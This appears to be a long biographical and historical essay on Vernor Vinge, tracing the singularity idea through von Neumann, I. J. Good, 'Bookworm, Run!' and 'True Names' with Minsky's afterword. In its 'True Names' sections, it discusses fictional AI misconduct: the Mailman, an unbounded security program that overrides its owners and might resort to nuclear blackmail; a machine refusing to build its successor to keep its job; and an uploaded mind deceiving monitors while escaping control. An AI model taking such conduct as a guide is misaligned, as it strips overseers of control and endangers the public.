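# Vernor Vinge: mathematics professor, novelist and author of the 1993 singularity essay

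## Vinge's two careers and the question about his idea

Vernor Steffen Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician who taught at San Diego State University for 28 years and wrote science fiction, mostly in the vacations. He is best known for predicting that technology will at some point create minds more intelligent than any human, and that people will not be able to foresee what happens after that. He called this the technological singularity. He first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and explained the idea at length in 1993 for a NASA-sponsored symposium. By then he had been writing fiction about enhanced minds for three decades.

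In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, Blaschke essentially asked Vinge whether the idea of the singularity came from his science or his fiction. Vinge replied that he could not tell which was the heavier influence, and that he did not think his mathematics gave him any special qualification for such conclusions. His answer is modest and perhaps accurate, but it leaves the question open, so it makes sense to look first at what each career consisted of.

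### The life

Vinge was born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, on 2 October 1944, and moved with his family to East Lansing, Michigan, where his father taught geography at Michigan State University. His mother was also a geographer. These details come from the New York Times obituary, which Artdaily reprinted as *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*. According to the Hugo Book Club Blog, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee linked to a computer, in 1962 as a high-school senior. It appeared in print four years later, after the British magazine New Worlds had run his first published story, "Apartness", in June 1965.

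Vinge had been a published writer for six years when he received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He earned his bachelor's degree in 1966, the year the American magazine Analog printed "Bookworm, Run!", and his master's in 1968. His first novel, *Grimm's World*, came out in 1969.

He joined San Diego State in 1972 and in the same year married Joan Dennison, who became a well-known science fiction writer as Joan D. Vinge. They divorced in 1979. He wrote little in that decade, and told Blaschke this was partly because he had just started teaching. Even after he returned to serious writing, he wrote almost entirely in the summers and at Christmas, stopping for the day once he had five pages. "True Names", a 1981 novella about hackers in a shared virtual world, established his reputation.

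Vinge won the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year, only late in his career. He won for the novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1993 (a tie with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*), *A Deepness in the Sky* in 2000 and *Rainbows End* in 2007, and for the novellas "Fast Times at Fairmont High" in 2002 and "The Cookie Monster" in 2004.

In 2000 he retired to write full time. John Carroll, a computer science colleague and later the executor of his estate, told the Times in an email that other people could do the teaching but nobody else could write the novels. Vinge told Blaschke that he had dreamed of writing four times as much, since he would have four times the hours, but had feared he would write less without the stimulation of talking to people on campus. His output fell somewhere in between. His last novel, *The Children of the Sky*, appeared in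 2011. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, he published only two very short pieces after that, both in the journal Nature. He died of Parkinson's disease in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024.

### The mathematics

Vinge's doctorate was in mathematics, although the Hugo Book Club Blog called it a PhD in computer science. The blog did give the correct thesis title, "Solutions to Extremal Problems in E^p Spaces", which is plainly mathematical. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vernor S. Vinge* page has the same title (with "Extremal" misspelled), the year 1971 and the adviser, Stefan E. Warschawski. The Times obituary lists all three of his degrees as mathematics, and the short biography introducing *Vernor Vinge* (2008), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, does the same for the two higher ones. The best evidence is a journal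 article, *Solutions to Extremal Problems in Ep Space* (Vinge, 1974), whose opening footnote traces the results to the dissertation he wrote under Warschawski. The whole article is complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers.

An extremal problem involves finding the candidate in a class that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. A familiar example is finding the shape that encloses the most land with a fence of a given length. Vinge's candidates were functions, and the quantity was a distance.

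He started with a bounded region of the complex plane whose edge, C, consists of finitely many closed curves, and with a function f that has values only on that edge. The candidates F are holomorphic inside the region, meaning differentiable in the complex sense, which is a very demanding kind of smoothness. They must also stay under control near the edge. Mathematicians call this class E^p, where the number p fixes how one adds up the errors (p = 2 is ordinary least squares). Given a fixed weight g, the task is to choose F so that

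‖f − gF‖_p

is as small as it can be. In other words, how closely can a well-behaved function imitate an arbitrary one along the boundary?

Two Soviet mathematicians, Tumarkin and Havinson, had already shown that exactly one best F exists for p strictly between 1 and infinity. Vinge worked out how to compute it. He derived an equation that the best function must satisfy, which is linear when p = 2. He solved the linear equation by adding up successive powers of an operator whose size is below 1, as in a geometric series, so that each further term shrinks the possible error by at least a fixed factor. For smoother data he recast the problem as an integral equation and obtained approximations whose largest error anywhere on the boundary shrinks to zero. The US Air Force and NASA partly funded the work, none of which concerned machines or intelligence.

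That seems to be the only research article he published in the field. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists no doctoral students.

### Into computer science

Vinge began by teaching mathematics at San Diego State, but he told the Times that he changed subject after he started playing with real computers in the early 1970s. By the end of the decade he was teaching networks and operating systems. This change explains most of the confusion over his title, since one department housed both subjects for much of his career. He signed the 1993 essay from the Department of Mathematical Sciences, and *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's mid-1990s interview with him in Wired, introduced him as an associate professor of math sciences. San Diego State's *Emeritius* page now lists him under computer science for the whole of 1972 to 2000.

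Vinge did not resume research after he changed subject. The *Vernor Vinge* page in dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists only four items, dated 1992 to 2007, all of them conference panels or talks. Two were at the main conference on human–computer interaction, where the organizers had invited science fiction writers to predict future interfaces. Vinge's own list, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, adds a 1995 talk on the satellites of asteroids, given at a conference for MATLAB users, and his essays and lectures on the singularity and related themes. In 2001 Katie Hafner profiled him for The New York Times, in an article that Leitl (2001) copied to a mailing list as *NYTimes on Vinge*. She observed that he published no technical papers on computer networks or machine intelligence, and wrote, "He writes science fiction."

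Vinge was trained in mathematics and knew computers from teaching, but he did no research on the singularity, the subject that made him famous. People who call it a scientist's prediction are relying on his credentials in a different field.

### Three uses of the word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or curve stops behaving as it does elsewhere. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry describes the popular image, a graph that veers off to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. Darling's short reference article *singularity* also counts a cusp or an isolated point. Complex analysts sort singularities by severity. Some disappear once a single missing value is filled in. At a pole, the function goes to infinity in an orderly way. Near an essential singularity, it approaches no limit and comes as close as you like to every value. Vinge used the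 word in his 1974 article, where one of his integral equations contains a function that can grow without limit when two boundary points meet. He called this a "weak singularity" and removed it by applying the same operation enough times to smooth it out.

"Singularity" also has a meaning in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though physicists still argue over its definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion is that a spacetime is singular if some path through it ends after a finite length and cannot be continued in any extension of the spacetime. Black holes generally contain such paths. Many physicists take this prediction as a sign that the theory fails there, while others think it may describe something real and very strange.

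Vinge took the image of a singularity from physics. In a 1983 column for the magazine Omni, he described the coming transition as being as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the column as its earliest example of the word's new sense. The comparison is slightly loose. The event horizon, the boundary that light cannot recross, hides the inside of a black hole from outsiders. The singularity lies further in, where general relativity breaks down. Vinge wanted the image to convey both that we cannot see past the transition and that our ways of predicting stop working there. By the time he wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he had settled on the failure of prediction and defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded".

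When Kelly suggested that "singularity" referred to a mathematical function going to infinity, Vinge said he used the word because things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable". He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. He did write in 1993 of an "exponential runaway", but an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because its value is finite on every date.

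In a 2001 interview with Locus, Vinge said the fundamental cause of the singularity was technology creating "something that is smarter than human". He saw rapid change as a consequence. Without smarter-than-human intelligence, he argued in the 1993 essay, we would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. Others soon took speed to be the defining feature. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in Analog, a character who credits the idea to Vinge explains that the singularity will come when technology changes too fast for anyone to keep up.

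### AI and IA

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users could be considered superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

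Vinge noted that people who talk about superhuman intelligence usually have in mind the first route, artificial intelligence (AI), in which somebody builds a separate mind. He grouped the networks and the interfaces as intelligence amplification (IA), which keeps the human mind and improves the tools around it. By this standard, any improvement in how people find or share information is already a small gain in intelligence, and Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good 1993 workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He thought IA was very likely the easier route, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, while a builder of AI must first work out what a mind is and then make one. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and a direct brain link for stroke victims, who he thought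 would gain a great deal from as little as 100 bits per second.

AI and IA overlap. Vinge expected results in each to help the other, and a network that "wakes up" with its users inside it could count as either. The distinction still matters for tracing the idea's history, because the two have different origins. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, usually named as the idea's scientific ancestor, is about a machine that designs better machines, while Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" is about amplification.

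### Three answers and the evidence for them

Vinge's idea of the singularity may be a scientific one that his novels only publicized. It may instead come from science fiction, and his symposium paper may have restated a novelist's problem in academic form. Or science and science fiction may have influenced each other so much that nobody can separate their contributions. Four kinds of evidence bear on the question: who stated the idea first, what Vinge cited, who took up the idea, and whether he argued for it or told it as a story.

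If the idea belongs to science, scientists should have stated it first, in scientific venues, and Vinge should have learned it from them. Researchers should then have tried to refine or refute it. The text should make an argument that doesn't depend on fictional characters, and its claims should be open to being proved wrong. The 1993 essay does well on this last test because Vinge gave dates for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. But there is little research on the idea, which counts against treating it as science.

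The case that Vinge's idea came from science fiction depends on stories that predate the papers and signs that he met the problem as a writer. His Omni column contains one such sign. He complained there that the singularity already troubled science fiction writers, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, a problem scientists don't face. It also matters who first took the idea seriously, and in 2008 Locus called the 1993 essay hugely influential among science fiction writers.

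Citations need the most care as evidence of where Vinge got his idea. The essay's list of thirty sources includes Good's paper, but that doesn't establish that the idea came from science. Vinge told Locus in 2001 that in the essay he had "tried to look at precursors", and he told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper. A paper he found after forming the idea could not have been its source, so when he read something matters more than whether he cited it. In some cases there may be no influence to trace, since Vinge believed that people who think about technical progress run into the problem mostly independently of one another.

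Any novelist with a doctorate will show traces of both careers, so finding them in Vinge is not enough to conclude that his two careers cannot be separated. *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009) reports that he subscribed to Science and Nature and judged online search by how closely it matched Murray Leinster's old story "A Logic Named Joe". Nine of the thirty sources in his 1993 essay are fiction, two of them his own, though the count depends on how one classifies *The End of Man?*, a tale about computers that the physicist Hannes Alfvén published under a pseudonym.

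Reading both science and fiction proves little, though. Stronger evidence would be a specific step that needed both, such as a plot that would not work and so became a thesis for a scientific audience, or a researcher who used a story as the plan for something to build. If every such step in an episode runs in one direction, from laboratory to novel or from novel to laboratory, then science and fiction can be separated.

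## How the idea took shape, from von Neumann and Good to Vinge's 1983 column

In his 1993 essay, Vinge credited the scientists John von Neumann and I. J. Good with foreseeing the singularity. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and design early electronic computers. Vinge quoted a few lines about von Neumann and a few by Good. The quotations are accurate but read differently in their original context, and some of Good's lines that Vinge left out bear directly on whether the idea came from science.

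### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

Von Neumann's remark comes from a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend who had known him for 25 years. Ulam wrote it for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled his friend's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science and turn to entirely different things. In the next sentence, which Vinge quoted, Ulam recalled a conversation centered on the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, "which gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as people knew it could not go on.

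Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word. Vinge took the sentence as a paraphrase of von Neumann, which is the natural reading, though Ulam may have been summarizing what both men said. The exact wording may also be unreliable. In a letter of 30 December 1957, now in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ulam Obituary* file, Ulam told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that he had a deadline and that his draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though there would be time for changes.

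"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for the most severe kind of singularity. A page later Ulam borrowed from the same field again, writing that von Neumann knew ancient history in astonishing detail and projected it forward by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it isn't, and it works along a given path until the path runs into a singularity. The two images fit together, since a historian could extrapolate up to the singular point but no further, though Ulam may or may not have intended this. He added that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War had come true, but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely just after it had not happened.

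Vinge saw one large difference between this idea and his own. He thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman minds. Von Neumann's own writing supports this reading. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an article for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology could go on advancing, but that the accelerating industrial revolution had hit an absolute limit. It had used up its safety factor, the geographical and political room into which industry had been expanding since the eighteenth century. His argument doesn't require a mind better than a human one.

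Ulam's sentence is therefore a precedent for Vinge's use of the word and for the idea of a break in history, but not for the cause. Vinge may not have taken the word from Ulam. When he explained the term in 1983, he compared the transition to a black hole, which is weak evidence that he came across Ulam's article later.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good came much closer in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which built on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of the paper is about the brain. Good modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how groups of neurons store meanings, and guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters, that would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. The argument that made the paper famous takes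 up one paragraph near the front.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

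The early steps of Good's argument follow from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything must beat everyone at designing machines. An explosion needs the further assumption that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, which Good did not state or defend in the paragraph. If each generation of machines improved on its parent by only half as much as the parent improved on the grandparent, the total gain would never exceed twice the first one, however many generations followed.

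Good answered an objection from the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, so Good suggested that the ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He was unsure whether the figure should be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

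Good had been making the argument for years. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he proposed that once people had designed a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. The result would be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and he said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

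In the lecture, Good also made an argument about speed that he did not repeat in the famous paragraph. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones. That gave him a reason to favor research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, since useful partial results would slow the transition and give people time to adapt. The later dispute over hard and soft takeoff is about the same question, whether the passage to superhuman intelligence would be sudden or slow enough for people to respond.

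Good's forecast moved later between the two texts. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1988. This estimate assumed that it would arrive within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In the 1965 paper he judged it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

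### The sentences behind the ellipsis

Vinge quoted Good's famous paragraph up to the point about keeping the machine under control, then used an ellipsis to skip to Good's forecast. The omitted text includes Good's remark that it is curious how seldom anyone makes this point outside science fiction, followed by the sentence "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Good thought that fiction writers had already been making the point, but Vinge's quotation leaves this out. There is no reason to suspect Vinge of hiding anything. The ellipsis covers about 45 pages, since the definition comes near the beginning of the paper and the forecast in its conclusions, and he broke off where the argument ends. Still, it is an odd omission for a science fiction writer. Readers who know Good only through Vinge's essay see a scientist who reached the idea solely by reasoning about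 machines.

In his next paragraph, Good discussed a story, which he did not name, about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He treated the plot as an objection and answered that the machine could improve itself beyond recognition by adding new equipment. Further on, he conceded that his remarks about people fearing, respecting and perhaps loving such machines might seem fanciful, but he considered them real and urgent, and worth attention outside science fiction too.

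Good's references don't show whether he got the idea from a story. For the intelligence explosion he cited three works, all his own: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer D. R. Hartree, the IBM lecture, and an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he co-edited. He cited no science fiction, although he had just credited it with the thought. He may have read the idea in a magazine before 1951, or he may equally have worked it out himself and then noticed that storytellers had it too. His remark does show that he didn't think science had discovered the idea and fiction had borrowed it.

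Vinge also cut Good's forecast short, ending his quotation at the words about the last invention that man need make. Good went on to say that the intelligence explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", which is the nearest he came to Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what lies beyond the singularity. Vinge then wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of that kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

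Vinge's complaint is a little harsh on Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1958 and redundancy in 1965, and who asked at the start of the paper how he could possibly guess the principles on which later machines would work. But Good did call the future unimaginable and then go back to discussing neurons. As a statistician he could leave the subject there, but a novelist who wants to set a story in that future cannot, and Vinge had run into this difficulty long before he wrote about Good.

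### A chimpanzee and an unwritable sequel

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, the year before Good finished the first draft of his paper, and as a high-school student he is very unlikely to have seen an IBM research report. In the story, the US government has wired a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons to a computer memory. Someone has also connected that computer to the government's main databank by mistake, so Norman can draw on everything the government knows and a good deal of fiction. Afraid of punishment, he breaks out of the laboratory and uses plots from that fiction to plan an escape to Canada with the help of Soviet agents. The authorities' own security systems prevent them from disconnecting him. He eventually runs out of range of the computer and becomes an ordinary chimpanzee again.

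In the closing pages, American officials decide never to try the experiment on a person, for fear that an amplified human could conquer the world. Then they learn from the captured agents that the Soviet Union has already enhanced a dog and plans to enhance one of its leaders next, and conclude that they may have to do the same. Vinge told Blaschke that the ending touched on some consequences of a singularity. He did not yet have the term, but he had "the way that things might change radically". The officials reason that whoever abstains lets a rival get there first. Vinge would use the same reasoning in 1993 to argue that no government could prevent the singularity.

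The story works because the computer raises Norman's intelligence only to about the reader's level, and a reader can follow an animal that thinks like a clever person. The obvious sequel would raise a human being's intelligence by the same amount, but then neither the reader nor the author could follow the hero's thinking.

Vinge proposed a story of this kind to John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog, who had published "Bookworm, Run!", but Campbell turned it down. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, gives his answer as "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", citing Vinge's account in his story collection. A short online note titled *YouCannotWriteThatStory* gives much the same reply, but in that version Campbell includes himself among the people who can't. The exchange must have taken place before Campbell died in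 1971.

Campbell apparently thought that nobody could describe superhuman thinking in terms a human would understand, which was a discouraging answer for a writer in his twenties. Authors do have ways to portray a mind that is only quicker or better informed than their own. A detective novelist knows the solution in advance and can spend a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a second. Daniel Keyes had already used a diary in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) to follow a man through an operation that makes him a genius. These methods help much less with a mind that has thoughts no human could have, and Campbell's answer looks sound for that case.

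Vinge found that Campbell's point about a single character also applied to whole settings. He told Blaschke that he liked hard science fiction, which tries to extrapolate consistently from known science, and also liked stories on the enormous scale of Olaf Stapledon, the British author whose *Star Maker* covers the history of the universe. These tastes conflicted, because an honest extrapolation now put interstellar and even interplanetary empires in an era when humans would no longer be in charge. "That's sad," he said, since neither he nor his audience was post-human. The problem had shaped his work "almost from the beginning", he said.

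His early stories bear him out. "Just Peace" (1971), which he wrote with William Rupp, includes a civilization far beyond present understanding, but the action takes place 19 light-years away from it, on a colony with roughly the technology of the 1970s. In "Bomb Scare" (1970), two beings are about to blow up a star. Their species has supervised its own evolution for more than 100,000 years and turns out to descend from humanity. Vinge manages to portray these post-humans by making them naughty children, whose mother arrives and demands to know what they are doing. "Apartness" takes place after a nuclear war has ruined the northern hemisphere, the device he would later grumble about in Omni. That story alone would be weak evidence, because plenty of writers in the 1960s began with a nuclear war for reasons other than avoiding superhuman minds.

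### From a conference panel to a magazine column

Vinge named the problem on a 1982 panel at AAAI-82, an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The evidence for what he said is his own recollection two decades later. He told Blaschke that his basic idea had not changed since, only his estimates of which technology would lead to the singularity first. If so, the AI researchers heard the full claim, including that the world after the singularity would be "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before it.

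Within a year he had put it in print. His column appeared in January 1983 in "First Word", the opinion page of Omni, a glossy magazine that ran popular science alongside fiction. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction*, lists it as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". An online timeline, History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, misdates the column to January 1993 and describes it as naming the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine. The description is also somewhat suspect, because "ultraintelligent machine" is Good's phrase, and a reader who trusted it might conclude that Vinge had read Good by the time he wrote the column.

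In his 1983 Omni column, Vinge presented the coming transition as a fact about the human future and the trouble of science fiction writers as one of its early effects. He had met the writers' trouble first, when an editor told him that nobody could write a certain character and he then found that nobody could honestly write the settings he loved. The link has some logic, since hard science fiction writers extrapolate for a living. If one of them gets stuck, the fault may lie with that writer, but if careful writers working separately all get stuck at about the same distance ahead, the obstacle may be in the future itself. Vinge made this point in 1993, when he wrote that these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which had once been millions of years away and was now close.

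This argument has two weaknesses. The writers read one another's magazines, so they were hardly independent witnesses, although Vinge believed that people were running into the problem on their own. More seriously, a failure to imagine the future cannot show that any particular thing will happen. Nobody in 1880 could have written a realistic novel about 1980, and superhuman minds were not the reason. His answer was that the singularity is different in kind. A patient teacher could have explained a computer to a Victorian, but Vinge thought no explanation would let an unaided human understand the world after the singularity. This assumes that superhuman minds will exist, and the writers' difficulty is no evidence of that. In 1993 Vinge instead based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

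Vinge never claimed that the people who foresaw the singularity were mainly scientists. When he wrote that recognition of the "cataclysm" had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, he cited three works of fiction and his own Omni column. The fiction was "Bookworm, Run!", Hannes Alfvén's tale about computers, and Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music", in which everything changes in a matter of hours.

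## "True Names" (1981) and Marvin Minsky's afterword

Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a story about a superhuman character. In "True Names" Vinge wrote about two such characters and kept the story readable by making them superhuman only briefly.

The idea for "True Names" came from a joke Vinge made online. As he told Kelly, his university acquired a small computer with dial-in lines in 1978 or 1979, and he was using it from home when a stranger began typing to him through a program called Talk. Each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge finally signed off by claiming to be a personality simulator, a program that imitates a person, and then realized that he had lived a science fiction story. He also told Hafner (2001), in *A Scientist's Art*, that teaching networks and operating systems constantly gave him ideas for fiction. He wrote the novella between June 1979 and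 January 1980, and Dell published it in 1981.

### The Other Plane

The hero of *True Names* (Vinge, 1981) is Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in Northern California. Under the name Mr. Slippery, he also belongs to the Coven, a club of expert computer vandals who call themselves warlocks. A warlock's "true name" is his legal identity, and anyone who learns it can blackmail him. Agents of the Department of Welfare discover Pollack's true name by searching successful artists and novelists for people with the right talents. They tell him that unless he helps them find another warlock, the Mailman, they will take away his license to use a computer, without which he could hardly get a job.

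The government has relied on automated planning for thirty years, and someone has been changing the programs that interpret the law and allocate resources. Investigators noticed only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper. They can check the programs directly only in the older departments, where about thirty percent show tampering.

Pollack hunts the Mailman in the Other Plane, an imaginary landscape that warlocks share and that represents the world's data networks. He enters it through a Portal, whose five scalp electrodes exchange signals with his brain. Vinge gave the Portal a capacity of about 50,000 baud, some 170 times that of the modem he had used for the Talk conversation but less than a flat video channel needs. He explained that the Portal supplies only cues and the user's imagination adds the cold air and damp boots,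 much as a reader pictures a whole room from a few dozen words. The user has to interpret the cues correctly or he drops back into the real world.

The scenery stands for operations on real computers. A row of stones across a swamp represents the route from one network to the next. A spider that drops in front of the traveler is a kind of password check, since each species requires a different response. At the gate of the Coven's castle, visitors must satisfy Alan, a personality simulator that appears as a lava creature in an asbestos Alan Turing T-shirt. Two of the warlocks argue that magical imagery suits the mind better than files and protocols do. Mr. Slippery partly agrees, but thinks people also use it because it is fun.

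Mr. Slippery joins forces with Erythrina, the most capable member of the Coven after the Mailman and perhaps one other. With passwords from the government, they take over computers across North America and then most of the world. The flood of data nearly destroys Mr. Slippery until Erythrina tells him to let the computers process it for him, as parts of the brain process input from the senses. They then read fifty years of military and diplomatic records in moments, including the travel vouchers.

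A reader can follow this because it is what a clever clerk would do with unlimited time. When the characters' thinking itself changes, Vinge mostly reports the change without showing it. He writes that Erythrina's smile now has meanings she could not have conveyed before, but not what they are. Once Pollack is back in his body, he can barely remember what he was, and compares himself to a fish trying to imagine the feelings of a man in an airplane. This approach let Vinge come close to what Campbell had prohibited without doing it.

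### The Mailman

The Mailman's only presence in the Coven's hall is an old printing terminal, and his replies to messages typed there take between an hour and a week. Erythrina suspects that the delay is the time a signal takes to travel, which would put him at least half an hour away at the speed of light, probably in the asteroid belt. Since no human has gone that far, she proposes that he is the advance party of an alien invasion.

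She is wrong about the aliens, but right that the delay is the key to his identity. After the two warlocks have destroyed his defenses, she traces him to a project of the US National Security Agency. About ten years earlier, a team there had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small core program designed to run inside large systems and gradually gain power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. The managers canceled the project because it was expensive and they saw the resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power. Erythrina guesses that someone carelessly left a copy running, and that it grew along with the networks.

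The Mailman replies slowly because he needs hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness. Ordinary programs handle everything that has to happen quickly. Erythrina estimates that he had 15 to 20 hours of humanlike awareness in several years of running. If "several" means three, that is two to three seconds an hour, which agrees with her description.

The Mailman also reverses Vinge's joke on the Talk program, in which a person pretended to be a program and excused himself by saying that a long conversation would expose him. The Mailman is a program that takes a day to compose each answer, so it doesn't have this problem. The warlocks are sure that no simulator could fool them for long, and they never suspect one.

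Vinge returned to the slow mind, a plot device in his 1981 story, in his 1993 essay, which one website reproduces as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He called it a "far-fetched possibility" that people could make the equivalent of a human on weaker hardware if they accepted a being that was literally slow. He thought it much more likely that developing the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain.

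Erythrina pities the Mailman because he was only doing what his designers had built him to do, which was to protect the system. He was protecting it from everyone, including its owners. She suspects that he would eventually have used nuclear blackmail. The machine is dangerous without malice or rebellion because Vinge gave it an assignment with no limit on how far to carry it out.

### Erythrina's copy

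Pollack later hears that something like the Mailman is still at work and resembles Erythrina. He flies across the country and picks up a gun he has had mailed to the Boston rail terminal, prepared to kill her if she has become a new tyrant. She turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old woman in a Providence apartment block who started out as a keypunch operator. She has had one stroke and expects another. In the Other Plane she compensates with a practical form of intelligence amplification, a program that keeps a backup of the last thirty seconds and reloads her short-term memory whenever her attention slips.

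She tells him that she has adapted the Mailman's kernel to accept any personality. Every time she goes online, she transfers a little more of herself, so that when her body dies she will go on living in the network. She will be slow like the Mailman, at least until she designs faster processors.

This is a hopeful ending for a woman who is losing her mind and her body. Pollack also foresees a time when everyone will own the computing power that now takes a whole planet's resources. But the same ending makes her dangerous in the same way as the Mailman, because she is running his software and already feeds the federal eavesdroppers a false conversation while she tells Pollack the truth. The best evidence of her goodwill is that she gave up power once before. After the battle, she and Pollack could have ruled the world, but they declined when she worked out that they would first have to destroy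 four to six major cities.

She concedes that Pollack could probably still stop her, and he decides not to. He reflects that every race must pass through a few years in which its slavery or greatness depends on the goodwill of one or two people. "Thank God it was Ery instead," he thinks. He has reason to trust the woman he knows, but he cannot know what she will want after her memory and speed have grown a thousandfold, and by then he will be unable to stop her. Vinge was less confident than Pollack when he spoke to Kelly in the mid-1990s. He compared a self that keeps growing to a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, then the Atlantic Ocean.

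### When Minsky wrote the afterword

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *True Risks?*, the historian of computing Janet Abbate writes that he devoted a keynote speech at a science fiction awards banquet to "True Names" shortly after it came out, and that this led to an invitation to write an afterword for the second edition. She dates the afterword to 1983, as did Kirkus Reviews in its review of a 2001 anthology that reprinted it.

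The correct date for the afterword is almost certainly 1984. Bluejay Books first printed the second edition in November 1984, with a 1984 copyright for the afterword. Minsky also wrote that the idea of icons had entered the mainstream with Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in January of that year. He may have drafted other parts of the text earlier.

A second version, on an MIT server, is dated 1 October 1984. Minsky (1984), *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, lacks most of the discussion of the novella, the discussion of whether Erythrina's copy would be Erythrina and, despite its label, the long passage in the printed text about the mind as a society. It ends with the risks of powerful machines. Some paragraphs appear twice in slightly different wording, so it looks like a working file. In the MIT version, Minsky predicted that new programming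 methods will "eventually" replace the old ones, whereas in print he wrote that people "will not much longer" build large systems in the old way.

### Icons and the end of programming

Minsky began by observing that people constantly use things they don't understand. They drive cars, for example, without knowing how engines work. They manage this by representing unfamiliar things with familiar symbols. He imagined an architect who invents a new way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door. If the architect adds a knob at waist height and an EXIT sign, every visitor will know what to do with it.

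In Minsky's view, an icon represents how someone can use a thing, not how the thing works, and it has to suit the user's own habits of mind. He thought this was why magic works as an interface in the Other Plane, and why Pollack sees the federal agent who watches him as a frog. Alan Kay's group at Xerox had developed such icons for personal computers in the 1970s, and Apple had made them popular. Attempts to draw icons of a program's inner workings had been less successful, which Minsky attributed to the amount of low-level detail.

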